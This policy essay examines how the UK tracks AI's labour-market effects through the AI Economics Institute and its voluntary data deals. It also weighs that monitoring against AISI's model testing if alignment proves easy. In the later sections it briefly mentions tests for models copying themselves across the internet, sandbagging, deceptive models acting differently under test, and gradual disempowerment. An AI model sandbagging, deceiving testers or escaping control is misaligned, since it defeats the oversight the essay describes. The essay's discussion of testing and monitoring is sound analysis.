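Humlum and Vestergaard could compare chatbot users with non-users because they had surveyed thousands of Danes about chatbots and could look up their pay. The British government also holds tax and payroll records, but it knows much less about who uses AI and for what. Since January 2026 it has tried to find out, first through a small unit and then through the institute that absorbed it. AI companies and employers hold most of the information, and ministers have so far asked for it but not compelled anyone to provide it.

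### The Future of Work Unit's assessment

In *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*, Vickers reports that the employment minister, Diana Johnson, said in a written answer in late 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions had made no current assessment of AI's potential effect on employment. Johnson added that the government was planning for a range of outcomes and watching the data. But a Whitehall source told Vickers that officials had commissioned several pieces of research, "none of it for external consumption".

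On 28 January 2026, the AI and Future of Work Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), published a review of the evidence, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*. Using estimates from the International Monetary Fund, the unit put about 70% of UK workers in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with about 60% in the United States, because services make up so much of the British economy. Roughly half of the exposed workers are less likely to lose their jobs because society may be unwilling to leave AI unsupervised in those roles. The unit cautioned that nobody had extensively checked such exposure scores against what later happened to the jobs.

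Its findings on productivity show how a large gain for one person can disappear in national figures. Experiments had found that AI made people between 20% and 59% faster, with the biggest gain in writing. But only about one in five firms used AI or planned to, and in firms that used it, fewer than a third of employees did. If all firms were the same size, that would be at most 7% of workers. Suppose AI makes those people 25% faster at a quarter of their work:

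0.07 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4%

Ordinary ups and downs in the economy would easily hide a 0.4% rise in output per worker. In a DSIT survey, 56% of firms using AI reported productivity gains, but these were the firms' own estimates.

On 2 February AISI published a pilot study, run with the unit, of how much AI models raise workers' productivity at common tasks. The unit had just described a weakness in studies of single tasks. Researchers usually specify a task more clearly than an employer would, and a firm that buys AI may become less productive while it trains staff and rearranges their work.

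The unit found that hiring was falling faster in occupations exposed to AI but did not conclude that AI was the cause, for the same reasons that the American studies disagree. The number of 16-to-24-year-olds in the UK working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024, but hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53% of the jobs lost in the country between October 2024 and August 2025.

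The unit admitted to five gaps in the evidence:

- whether AI adoption causes changes in employment or earnings
- which occupations and groups of people face the greatest risk or opportunity
- how many new jobs AI creates, and of what kind
- how quickly workers can move into new or altered roles
- how the tasks within each occupation are changing

It also proposed six groups of indicators for continuous monitoring. The last column of this table lists the likely holders of the data, most of whom the unit did not name.

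| Group | An example | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Length of tasks that agents can finish alone | AISI and other testers |
| Spread of AI | Adoption rates by size and sector of firm | Office for National Statistics (ONS), AI companies |
| Changes to jobs | Job adverts in exposed occupations | Recruitment sites, LinkedIn |
| Who gains and loses | Outcomes for early-career and experienced workers | Tax authority |
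| The wider economy | Employment, wages and the tax base | ONS, tax authority |
| New kinds of work | New roles and the skills employers want | Recruitment sites, LinkedIn |

The last four groups can all change for reasons unrelated to AI, so they cannot close the first gap without information on which firms adopted AI.

### An institute on AISI's model

The Treasury and DSIT launched the AI Economics Institute (AIEI) on 8 June 2026. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute took over the Future of Work Unit and its programme. It is separate from AISI but modelled on it, as a specialist body inside government with enough autonomy to move quickly and hire from outside the civil service.

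The institute's chair is Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics and is a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. A director and a chief economist lead the work under him. The government also promised an advisory board drawn from universities, business and labour market institutions, but did not name its members at the launch.

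The institute can tell ministers, for example, that junior hiring has fallen at firms that bought AI and explain what that means for their choices, but government departments set policy. Whittlestone and Clark feared that a measurement body would lose touch with policymakers. The government's answer is that "live policy questions" will shape the research, which should keep the work useful but also gives ministers influence over what the institute studies.

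The institute's plans for publication are more cautious than the unit's were. The unit intended to publish updates on its indicators if other departments agreed. Under its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the institute plans to collate regular indicators, give departments dashboards, and publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate. AISI also keeps some of its work private, but it has a stronger reason, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Figures showing a fall in graduate hiring would not help an attacker, though they may be politically embarrassing.

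The departments behind the institute were also promoting AI. They launched the institute at an "AI Adoption Summit", where ministers announced more than £200 million to help Britain become the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Johnson also leads a new prize for organisations that use AI to create jobs or help workers adapt to it.

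Wong (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem* that Johnson thinks the likely default is that AI will replace many people who do routine tasks, including white-collar workers at the start of their careers, though he stressed that it was too early to know for sure. The choice of a chair who says this publicly suggests that the government did not want only good news.

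### Models and scenarios

The institute gathers and analyses evidence on how AI is affecting the UK economy, and builds models and scenarios of the effects it might have. The evidence work covers productivity, jobs, how gains are divided between workers and owners, whether AI concentrates profits in fewer firms, and how it affects trade. The institute's remit does not include emotional dependence or persuasion.

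In the prospectus, the government criticised existing economic models for relying on untested assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, how easily it substitutes for workers, and how demand responds. In the call centre, the effect on jobs depends on demand. With a chatbot, ten agents can handle the calls that used to need fourteen. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs four fewer people. If cheaper service leads the company to take on 40% more calls, it needs 10 × 1.4 = 14 agents, as before. The technology and the speed of adoption are the same in both cases, so an economist could not work out which to expect by testing the AI model.

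Timing is just as uncertain. Vickers describes four scenarios for Britain modelled by researchers at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank. In the most likely scenario, AI displaces nearly 1.5 million workers over many years, extra redundancies peak at about 100,000 a year around 2040, and new kinds of work make up for the losses after a lag of about five years. In the worst, the lag is ten years, three million workers lose their jobs, and redundancies peak at 274,000 a year. This scenario assumes that AI is very good at replacing workers and creates no new products or services, which the researchers thought unlikely.

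AI companies are writing scenarios too. Anthropic's scenarios range from 2.4% to 15.4% annual economic growth, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). An economy would double in size in about 29 years at the lowest rate and about five at the highest. In Anthropic's fastest-growth scenario, unemployment is 12% overall and 18% among people who do cognitive work.

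In the article, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle criticises the way economists usually study AI. Nearly all of them look at how much more AI could help people produce, and few ask what the extra output would be for. Most of the AIEI's research questions have the same slant. If an AI system helps a patient understand a diagnosis at home for free, a programme built around productivity, wages and profits will probably miss that benefit. A company's scenarios are useful to a government, but a government that also adopts the company's framework may stop noticing what the framework omits.

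### What companies see and what the state sees

AI companies can see how customers use their tools, which tasks they use them for, and how this changes from month to month. The government noted at the launch that data from any single platform is incomplete.

A hypothetical law firm has 100 employees. Forty use one company's assistant through the firm's account. Thirty use a rival's chatbot, mostly on their own phones, and twenty use both.

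people using AI = 40 + 30 − 20 = 50

Suppose 50 people at a law firm use AI, and 20 of them use products from two different companies. The first company has 40 of these people as users and knows who their employer is. The second has 30 and knows only that they ask a lot of legal questions. Adding the two companies' figures gives 70 people instead of 50, and neither company knows whether the firm has stopped hiring trainees. The tax authority can see from the payroll that it has, but can't see any of the conversations.

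A complete picture requires matching these records through a shared identifier, such as the employer's registration number. This is simple for company accounts but nearly impossible for personal ones unless the user agrees. The matched records would still omit any use of open-weight models.

The priorities in the AIEI's prospectus include exploring access to companies' data on how customers use AI models and linking private data with public records. Even access to the public records needs negotiation, because at the launch the government promised only that the institute would work with the tax authority and the ONS "to explore what data could be made available".

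### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a joint statement with the government. They committed to "close collaboration" and to sharing "insights" into how Britain uses AI, partly by using figures the companies had already published. The government was to set up a working group with the four companies by the end of June 2026.

The wording commits the signatories to very little. A chart could count as an insight, and a company could meet part of the promise with material it was going to publish anyway. The statement does not list variables, set a timetable or provide for anyone to check the figures. Meta, whose assistant is built into some of the world's most popular apps, did not sign.

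Thirty-three employers, including BT, HSBC, NatWest and Rolls-Royce, signed a different document, the AI Adoption Insights agreement. The government wants aggregated information on how AI is changing roles, skills, employment levels and job quality, according to *AI and the workforce* (2026), a client note from the law firm CMS.

The data's usefulness depends largely on what "aggregated" means. If each employer reports totals for its own workforce, economists could link them to that employer's payroll records and follow the Danish method. If officials pool the answers of all 33 employers, they could not link them to any other records. They would have a survey of large companies that is much smaller than the surveys the ONS already runs.

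The signatories are also an unusual group. Several, including Microsoft, Salesforce, Oracle and Accenture, sell AI products or advice on using them. Two are business associations, and none is a supermarket, hotel chain or care home operator. The British Chambers of Commerce represents many small firms, but the agreement cannot show much about the smallest businesses. According to figures in the January assessment, only 14% of these used AI, compared with 36% of businesses with 250 or more employees.

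The list has some value as a test because it includes BT. CMS notes that BT announced in 2023 that it would cut 55,000 jobs by 2030 and replace 10,000 of them directly with AI. BT has now agreed to share information on how AI is affecting its workforce. If its figures let economists follow those 10,000 posts year by year, rather than only describing training courses, they will provide something that neither New York's checkbox nor the Challenger count has.

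The third arrangement is a partnership with LinkedIn, which the institute inherited from the Future of Work Unit. LinkedIn's data can show in near real time which skills employers ask for and how people move between jobs, but the data cover software developers far better than cleaners. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so one corporate group supplies the labour market data, signed the joint statement, and signed the employers' agreement twice.

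All three arrangements are voluntary, but the ONS can compel businesses. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947 lets it oblige them to answer surveys, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it require data that they already hold:

| Arrangement | What the state can learn | Can a company refuse? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Patterns of use on four companies' platforms | Yes | No link to jobs or pay |
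| Employers' agreement | How large firms say AI is changing work | Yes | Few and untypical firms |
| LinkedIn partnership | Skills, adverts, moves between jobs | Yes | People without profiles |
| ONS survey under the 1947 Act | Answers from a planned sample of firms | No | What respondents do not know |
| ONS data request under the 2017 Act | Data that companies already hold | No | What companies do not record |

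A compulsory survey would prevent bias from firms choosing whether to respond, but the person filling in the form may still not know what colleagues use, as in the US Census survey. Because AI companies are businesses, the ONS could presumably use the 2017 Act to obtain simple totals from them, such as their number of British business customers in each industry. It is much less clear whether the ONS could also demand records of conversations, and most people would want Parliament to debate that first.

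### Does voluntary data favour the people who supply it?

Companies that volunteer data can influence the results without falsifying anything, because they decide whether to take part, which figures to offer, and how to define them. For example, a company that counts a task as "augmented" whenever a person glances at the AI's output will report little automation.

Even mild reluctance can distort a small sample. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 large employers have cut junior hiring because of AI. If 5% of the other 800 volunteer their data but only 1% of the 200 do, the government hears from 42 companies:

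- 40 that have not cut junior hiring
- 2 that have

It would conclude that about 5% of large employers had cut junior hiring, when the true figure is 20%. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because the error comes from which employers volunteer data.

There is a reasonable case for using a working group instead of compelling companies to provide data. Officials who compel answers have to write their questions first, and nobody yet knows which questions to ask. A working group can look at what companies record, learn which figures are useful, and change its approach the following month. Compulsion can also be slow, as the US Federal Trade Commission's study of companion chatbots shows.

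AI companies have also volunteered figures that make them look bad. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users seem emotionally attached to ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported how often Claude flatters people who ask for advice. Anthropic's scenario with 12% unemployment is another example, although a forecast of enormous economic change also suggests to investors that the product is powerful.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the state can check the answers. Headcount is easy to check because employers must file payroll returns, whatever they claim about AI's effect on jobs. The cause of a fall in headcount is harder to establish, but officials could at least compare the employer with similar ones. Nothing outside an AI company records what its customers do with the product, so if the company classifies conversations wrongly, or in a way that favours itself, the government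 has no second source. It therefore makes sense to accept voluntary data from employers, at least for now, and to seek stronger rights over usage data, such as letting an independent researcher rerun the company's analysis on the original records.

Ministers have ruled out forcing employers to share their data, at least for now. CMS reports that some businesses fear this "light-touch" approach will become more onerous. That fear may help the institute, because companies that expect a law have a reason to cooperate before it passes.

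### After the change of government

The institute was six weeks old when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Burnham abolished DSIT, one of the institute's two parent departments. DSIT's work on AI moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Liz Kendall, who had launched the institute as technology secretary, lost that post. By October John Healey had replaced Rachel Reeves at the Treasury, so neither minister who had announced the institute was still responsible for it.

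Burnham also set up his own AI taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced on 24 July that Patrick Vallance, who had just stepped down as science minister, would chair it. Two bodies with distinguished chairs now have reason to advise ministers on AI, and the prime minister's will probably get their attention more easily.

The institute survived under the new government. Ahead of the Budget, the government allotted it £23 million over three years, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026). That is about £7.7 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives a different figure, £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The smaller sum may be part of the larger one, but the government did not explain how they relate,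 so adding them together would be a mistake.

AISI received an additional £120 million in the same package, more than five times as much as the AI Economics Institute, though the two sums may cover different periods. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the whole Budget contained over £700 million for AI. Measuring AI's economic effects is cheap by comparison, partly because the state already pays for the tax records and surveys this work uses.

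The institute appears to have published no research findings by early December 2026, only the two papers that announced its plans. This is not yet a bad sign, since AISI took a little over six months to publish its first technical results, in May 2024, when it had more than 30 technical staff. But AISI could start with models that people were already using, whereas the AIEI has to negotiate access to much of what it wants to study.

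## Whether monitoring is a better use of state expertise than model testing if alignment is easy

The British government's latest funding favours AISI, which mainly tests models, over the AI Economics Institute, which monitors effects. If alignment proved easy, ministers might want to move some of the testers to monitoring. The case for doing so would depend on what was left to test and how much the monitoring work needed the testers' skills.

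### What would be left to test

Testing models for misalignment is less useful if alignment is easy. If hardly any models deceived their operators or tried to escape their control, a team looking for those behaviours would mostly find nothing.

Much of what AISI tests has little to do with disobedience, though. Its research agenda lists six areas of risk, and only one, autonomous systems, is mainly about models acting against their operators. In that area AISI has built 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also studies *sandbagging*, deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. In three other areas (cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime), the danger is that a person asks for something harmful and gets it, and an obedient model would help that person. Work in the remaining two, societal resilience and human influence, already consists largely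 of monitoring AI's effects.

Tests for misuse would still lose some of their value. If alignment is easy, a model will refuse fraudsters when its developer wants it to, and officials who test whether it helps with fraud will find little. The risk would then come from developers who do not want their models to refuse, and from people who retrain a model after its release.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expected more and more organisations to be able to build such models. They cited an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. Some developers leave out safeguards on purpose, as the French company Mistral did with some open-weight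 models so that users could work on moderation themselves. Testing these models cannot make their developers add safeguards, but it can show officials what the models can do.

That knowledge is useful for only a short time. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. They oppose most government limits on releasing models, but accept that good testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also point out that attackers don't have to reorganise a company around AI, which is slow. A criminal can try a new hacking ability on a hospital the day he gets it, without the years a call centre may need to change how it works.

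### Finding out whether alignment is easy

Tests are also one of the ways to find out whether alignment is easy, so a government that stopped testing because the results looked good would stop collecting the evidence on which it based that decision. The UK government founded AISI to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and discovering later that alignment was not easy would be a very bad surprise.

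Good results prove only so much, however. When testers run many independent tasks and see no misbehaviour, statisticians have a rule of thumb for the highest rate of misbehaviour that is still plausible (with 95% confidence):

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

After 1,000 test runs without misbehavior, the true rate of misbehavior could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a system that carries out a million tasks a day would misbehave 3,000 times a day. Testers would need three million clean runs to lower the limit to once a day. This estimate assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which a deceptive model would not.

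Records of real use could reveal the rare cases, which is a reason to monitor AI after release. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, says that some risks surface only once companies and agencies are using a system, and that evaluation tends to lag behind deployment. But monitoring for these risks means checking whether the system still does what its developer intended. That needs much the same people as testing, and it doesn't measure AI's effects on jobs or emotional dependence.

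Wallich also describes how hard it is for the British state to hire these people. Security clearance is slow and can exclude experts who have not lived in the country for long, promotion rules are rigid, and name-blind recruitment can make an unusual specialist hard to spot. A government that disbanded its testers after a few years of reassuring results would need a long time to replace them. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues more generally for keeping governments' options open while there is deep uncertainty about what advanced AI will be able to do. That seems right for testing capacity, which costs little to keep compared with the harm of lacking it when it is needed.

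### Harms that a test of the model misses

Some products pass their tests and then do badly because of where people use them. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicts which patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Old patient records included that information, but at the bedside it came too late to help.

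Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a future close to an easy-alignment world. It calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero and that more research could settle the question. It treats deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. It expects AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations staying in control.

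If alignment is easy, mass job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality and concentrated power matter far more than AI catastrophes, because they come from people and companies using AI for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor make a clear case for monitoring. They want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, and they argue that safety research concentrates on harmful abilities and pays too little attention to what happens after release.

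*AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to spread slowly, though, which makes monitoring less urgent. If AI takes thirty years to change the economy, ordinary statistics will pick up the change in time. The paper cites a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024 but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are now more than two years old, and business adoption and the use of agents have grown a good deal since. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. If the reply is right, monitoring matters more, and instruments that take a year to report are too slow.

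*Safety first?* (2024), from the British Ada Lovelace Institute, reached a similar view of testing without assuming that alignment is easy. It drew on conversations with dozens of people who know about AI evaluation. It argued that developers can train a model on the test itself, and that a small change to a product can undo the safety features of the version officials examined. It also argued that nobody can judge the safety of a general-purpose model apart from its use. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and why, but AISI cannot know whether a model will be used to sort legal documents or to comfort a teenager.

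The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators to test particular products in particular settings, and suggested starting with tools the government was trialling on its own staff. This falls between model testing and effect monitoring, and the institute did not conclude that AISI should count jobs instead. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that when AISI changed its name in 2025, Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the institute, worried that nobody would take up the harms it was dropping, above all bias. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the institute asked governments to replace one-off compliance exercises with ongoing monitoring of AI in public services.

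AI companies monitor how people use their own products, but they can't see how people use their rivals' products. If a lonely man talks to three companion apps for forty minutes each every evening, each company sees a moderate user. Only someone who asks him, or who combines the three companies' records, would learn that he spends two hours a night with chatbots.

A university could survey a man who uses three AI apps just as well as a government could. Stein and colleagues answered this kind of objection by arguing that outside researchers have little capacity and little access to companies' information, and that companies have few incentives to share it. A state can require companies to answer and can pay for the same survey every year. But matching the man's conversations across the three apps would be going too far, so even a government would probably do better to ask people directly.

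### If obedient AI still weakens people's influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent a catastrophe. On its account, economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police. Once AI does these things more cheaply, competition will push firms and governments to use it, and they will lose a reason to care what people want, even if no AI system disobeys anyone. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

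If they are right, monitoring would matter a great deal in a world where alignment is easy, but the usual indicators could look reassuring for a long time. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them to workers, about the share that American workers have received for a century. A generation later it produces 300 and pays workers 90. Growth has been strong and workers earn 50% more, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 30%.

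Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest new measures. Statisticians could count AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, and record what fraction of major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Others could track how common close relationships between people and AI are, or how complicated new laws have become. Legal complexity is a poor measure, since tax codes were already very hard to understand long before AI. A deeper problem, which Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody has an outside standard for how well an economy or a culture serves the people in it. Of the work now under way, AISI's survey of companionship and its count of tools that let agents make payments come closest to these measures.

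Narayanan and Kapoor also expect smaller problems to accumulate and seriously harm society, but they think this is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power.

In this scenario the state is one of the institutions that stops needing its citizens, so officials who saw the trend in their data might have little reason to publish it. Governments should therefore write strict publication rules while ministers still depend on voters. The AI Economics Institute's promise of "selected analysis" is not a strict commitment.

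### What the information is worth

Some arithmetic with imaginary figures shows what the choice between testing and monitoring depends on. A unit could stand for £1 million.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is causing a hidden harm that will cost 100. A response, such as a retraining scheme, costs 15 and cuts the harm to 40. Without any data, the government can do nothing or respond just in case:

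do nothing = 0.2 × 100 = 20

respond anyway = 15 + (0.2 × 40) = 23

Doing nothing is slightly better. With perfect monitoring, the government responds only when the harm is real:

respond when needed = 0.2 × (15 + 40) = 11

The monitoring is worth the difference, 20 − 11 = 9. Less perfect monitoring is worth less:

| Monitoring | Expected cost | Value of the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – |
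| Finds every case in time | 11 | 9 |
| Finds half the cases in time | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| Finds every case, but so late that the response cuts the harm only to 70 | 17 | 3 |
| Finds every case, but nobody acts | 20 | 0 |

False alarms reduce these values further. If monitoring finds half the harmful cases but also raises the alarm in one in ten harmless ones, the unnecessary responses subtract 0.8 × 0.1 × 15 = 1.2 from its value, which falls from 4.5 to 3.3. Monitoring is also worth less when officials are already fairly sure of the answer. Once the chance of harm passes 25%, responding without data is better on average than doing nothing, so the only benefit of data is avoiding unnecessary responses.

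Now take a model test. It always finds a danger that would cost 200, and the developer can remove the danger completely for 20. Up to a 10% chance of danger, where fixing every model blindly would start to pay, the test is worth that chance multiplied by the 180 it saves:

| Chance of danger | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
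| 5% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The test is worth more than perfect monitoring if the chance of danger is above 5%, and more than monitoring that finds half the cases if it is above 2.5%. Easy alignment would remove only the part of that chance that comes from models misbehaving. If the chance is 10% today, with 6 points from misbehaviour and 4 from misuse, easy alignment leaves 4%, and the test is worth 7.2, less than perfect monitoring. If 3 points come from misbehaviour and 7 from misuse, easy alignment leaves 7%, and the test is worth 12.6, more than perfect monitoring. People who agree about alignment can therefore disagree about the budget because they disagree about how much of the danger comes from misuse.

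The size of the danger matters as much as its probability. For someone who fears a loss of 20,000 units instead of 200, the test is worth more than perfect monitoring even at a chance of one in two thousand. The example also leaves out the cost of the work. If testing cost 5 units and monitoring 1, roughly the ratio of new funding for the two British institutes, the probability at which they are equally valuable would rise from 5% to about 7%.

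Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of deciding. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for AI risks, so forecasters' estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a good objection to setting a budget by such a calculation, but it matters less if the example is only used to find where people disagree, since the 5% threshold follows from the assumptions whatever anyone believes about the true chance.

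Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong. Monitoring meets that standard because knowing who is losing work is useful whether or not alignment is easy. Testing before release also meets it, as long as developers don't end up needing a licence to release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also list technical expertise in government among the measures that nobody should regret. Their standard supports both kinds of work, but it doesn't help decide how to divide a fixed number of experts between them.

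### Whether monitoring needs AI specialists

AI specialists are scarce, and statistics offices can do much of the monitoring without them. The Census Bureau writes questionnaires, California sorts benefit claims by occupation, and Danish economists linked a survey to payroll records. A government that moved its AI specialists into monitoring would be paying extra for work that economists can do.

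In the earlier example, perfect monitoring is worth 9 units. If ordinary economists and statisticians could achieve 7 of them, specialists would add only 2, and would do more good by testing models whenever the chance of danger was above 2 ÷ 180, or about 1.1%. If specialists accounted for 6 of the 9 units, the threshold would be 3.3%.

The share of monitoring work that needs AI specialists is probably growing, because survey questions now have to distinguish agents from chatbots. Specialists also have to check how AI companies classify their customers' conversations, because statisticians can't rerun that analysis without understanding the model that did the classifying.

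Testers might not have to move to monitoring permanently. Wallich says that a training course he developed with one colleague at AISI has reached more than 400 civil servants. A few testers lent to a statistics office for six months to help design a survey and its categories might provide most of what the office lacks. The testing programme would lose little, even if alignment turned out to be hard.

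### Whether anyone acts on the results

In the example, perfect monitoring is worth nothing if nobody acts on it. Smoking is a similar real case. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against it after its dangers were widely understood.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" proposes that society reduce the harm AI does while taking as given which abilities exist and how they spread. It compares this to building sea walls, as distinct from cutting emissions, in climate policy. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder, block the harm, or repair the damage afterwards. For someone who loses a job to AI, a repair might be compensation larger than the lost wage. In the paper's cycle, society assesses the risks, chooses responses, puts them in place and measures whether they work. Monitoring helps with both the assessment and the measurement. Tests before release help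 only with the assessment, but they come earlier, which can leave time to prepare. For instance, two American research agencies paid for better defences in anticipation of AI that finds flaws in software.

If alignment were easy, most of the remaining work would be adaptation of this kind. That strengthens the case for monitoring only if somebody does that work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that resilience, their term for much the same thing, requires governments to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. They think the US federal government does these things badly, which is why restrictions on a few AI companies look so tempting.

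Testing can lead to action more directly than monitoring. AISI can tell a developer that a safeguard fails, and the developer can fix it before release without any new law. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that this depends on the developer's goodwill, and it called evaluation "meaningless" without the power to block a dangerous release. At the time, three of the four main developers had reportedly not given AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. AISI has since had early access to frontier models, according to GovInsider, but it still cannot stop a release. Testing and monitoring therefore both risk producing reports that nobody acts on. However, a developer who receives a test report has a reputation to protect, while it may not be obvious which ministry should respond to a monitoring report on junior hiring.

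Monitoring is more useful if a government chooses its response before the data arrive. For example, it could promise longer unemployment benefits in any occupation where claims stay 10% above their previous level for six months. Such a rule would sometimes respond to a downturn unrelated to AI, as it might have done in California in 2023. That would matter little, because an unemployed programmer needs the money whatever caused the layoff. Officials need strong evidence of cause to tax automation or ban a product, but much less to help people who are out of work.

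### The seven efforts side by side

The efforts in Britain, the United States and Denmark differ in speed, in how well they can establish cause, and in how far they need AI specialists:

| Effort | Instrument | Speed | Evidence that AI is the cause | AI skill needed | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's count of agent tools | Public code and download figures | About a month after the data end | Weak: no outcomes measured | High | None needed |
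| AISI's persuasion trials | Conversations assigned at random | Months | Strong for volunteers, weak for the public | High | None |
| AISI's dependence studies | Survey and month-long random trials | Months to a year | Strong for average attachment, weak for rare harm | High | None (in the US, the FTC can order companies to answer) |
| US Census survey | Questionnaire to businesses | Every two weeks | Very weak | Low, except for wording | None used |
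| New York and California job-loss data | Layoff notices and benefit claims | Monthly in California | Weak | Low | Employers must file notices |
| Danish study | Survey linked to state records | 15 months after the data ended | Fairly strong: compares users with non-users | Low to moderate | State already holds the records |
| UK AI Economics Institute | Company data, to be linked to public records | No findings yet | Fairly strong if the links work | Moderate | Companies volunteer; the ONS can compel some data |

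Fast, continuous instruments are poor at establishing cause. A government that wanted both timely data and causal evidence would need at least two instruments, such as a monthly indicator to detect a change and a linked study to investigate its cause. Legal power matters less than one might expect, since AISI produced the strongest causal evidence without compelling anyone. It matters most for obtaining AI companies' usage records.

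AI skill is most necessary in the first three rows, where testing and monitoring are almost the same. The persuasion trials, for example, ranked the models, as a tester would, and also measured how the conversations affected people's opinions.

AISI's research agenda describes other studies that do both and would still be useful if alignment were easy. In one, a detective chats with a hidden player and tries to work out the player's gender. Either role can be filled by an AI system or a person, so the study shows how well AI can deceive people and detect their deception. AISI also planned to compare how well inexperienced people carry out cyberattack tasks with an AI model and with only the internet. And it wanted to work with AI developers and the police to study the requests that criminals send to chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that little is known about how criminals and other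 attackers use AI, and this last project would help to fill that gap.

If alignment is easy, the specialists freed for other work would mainly be those who study whether models can escape human control. They are used to reading long, step-by-step records of what an agent did and finding where it went wrong. With a company's permission, they could read similar records to see how much of a job the company's agents now do. Calculating weights for a business survey would waste their skills.
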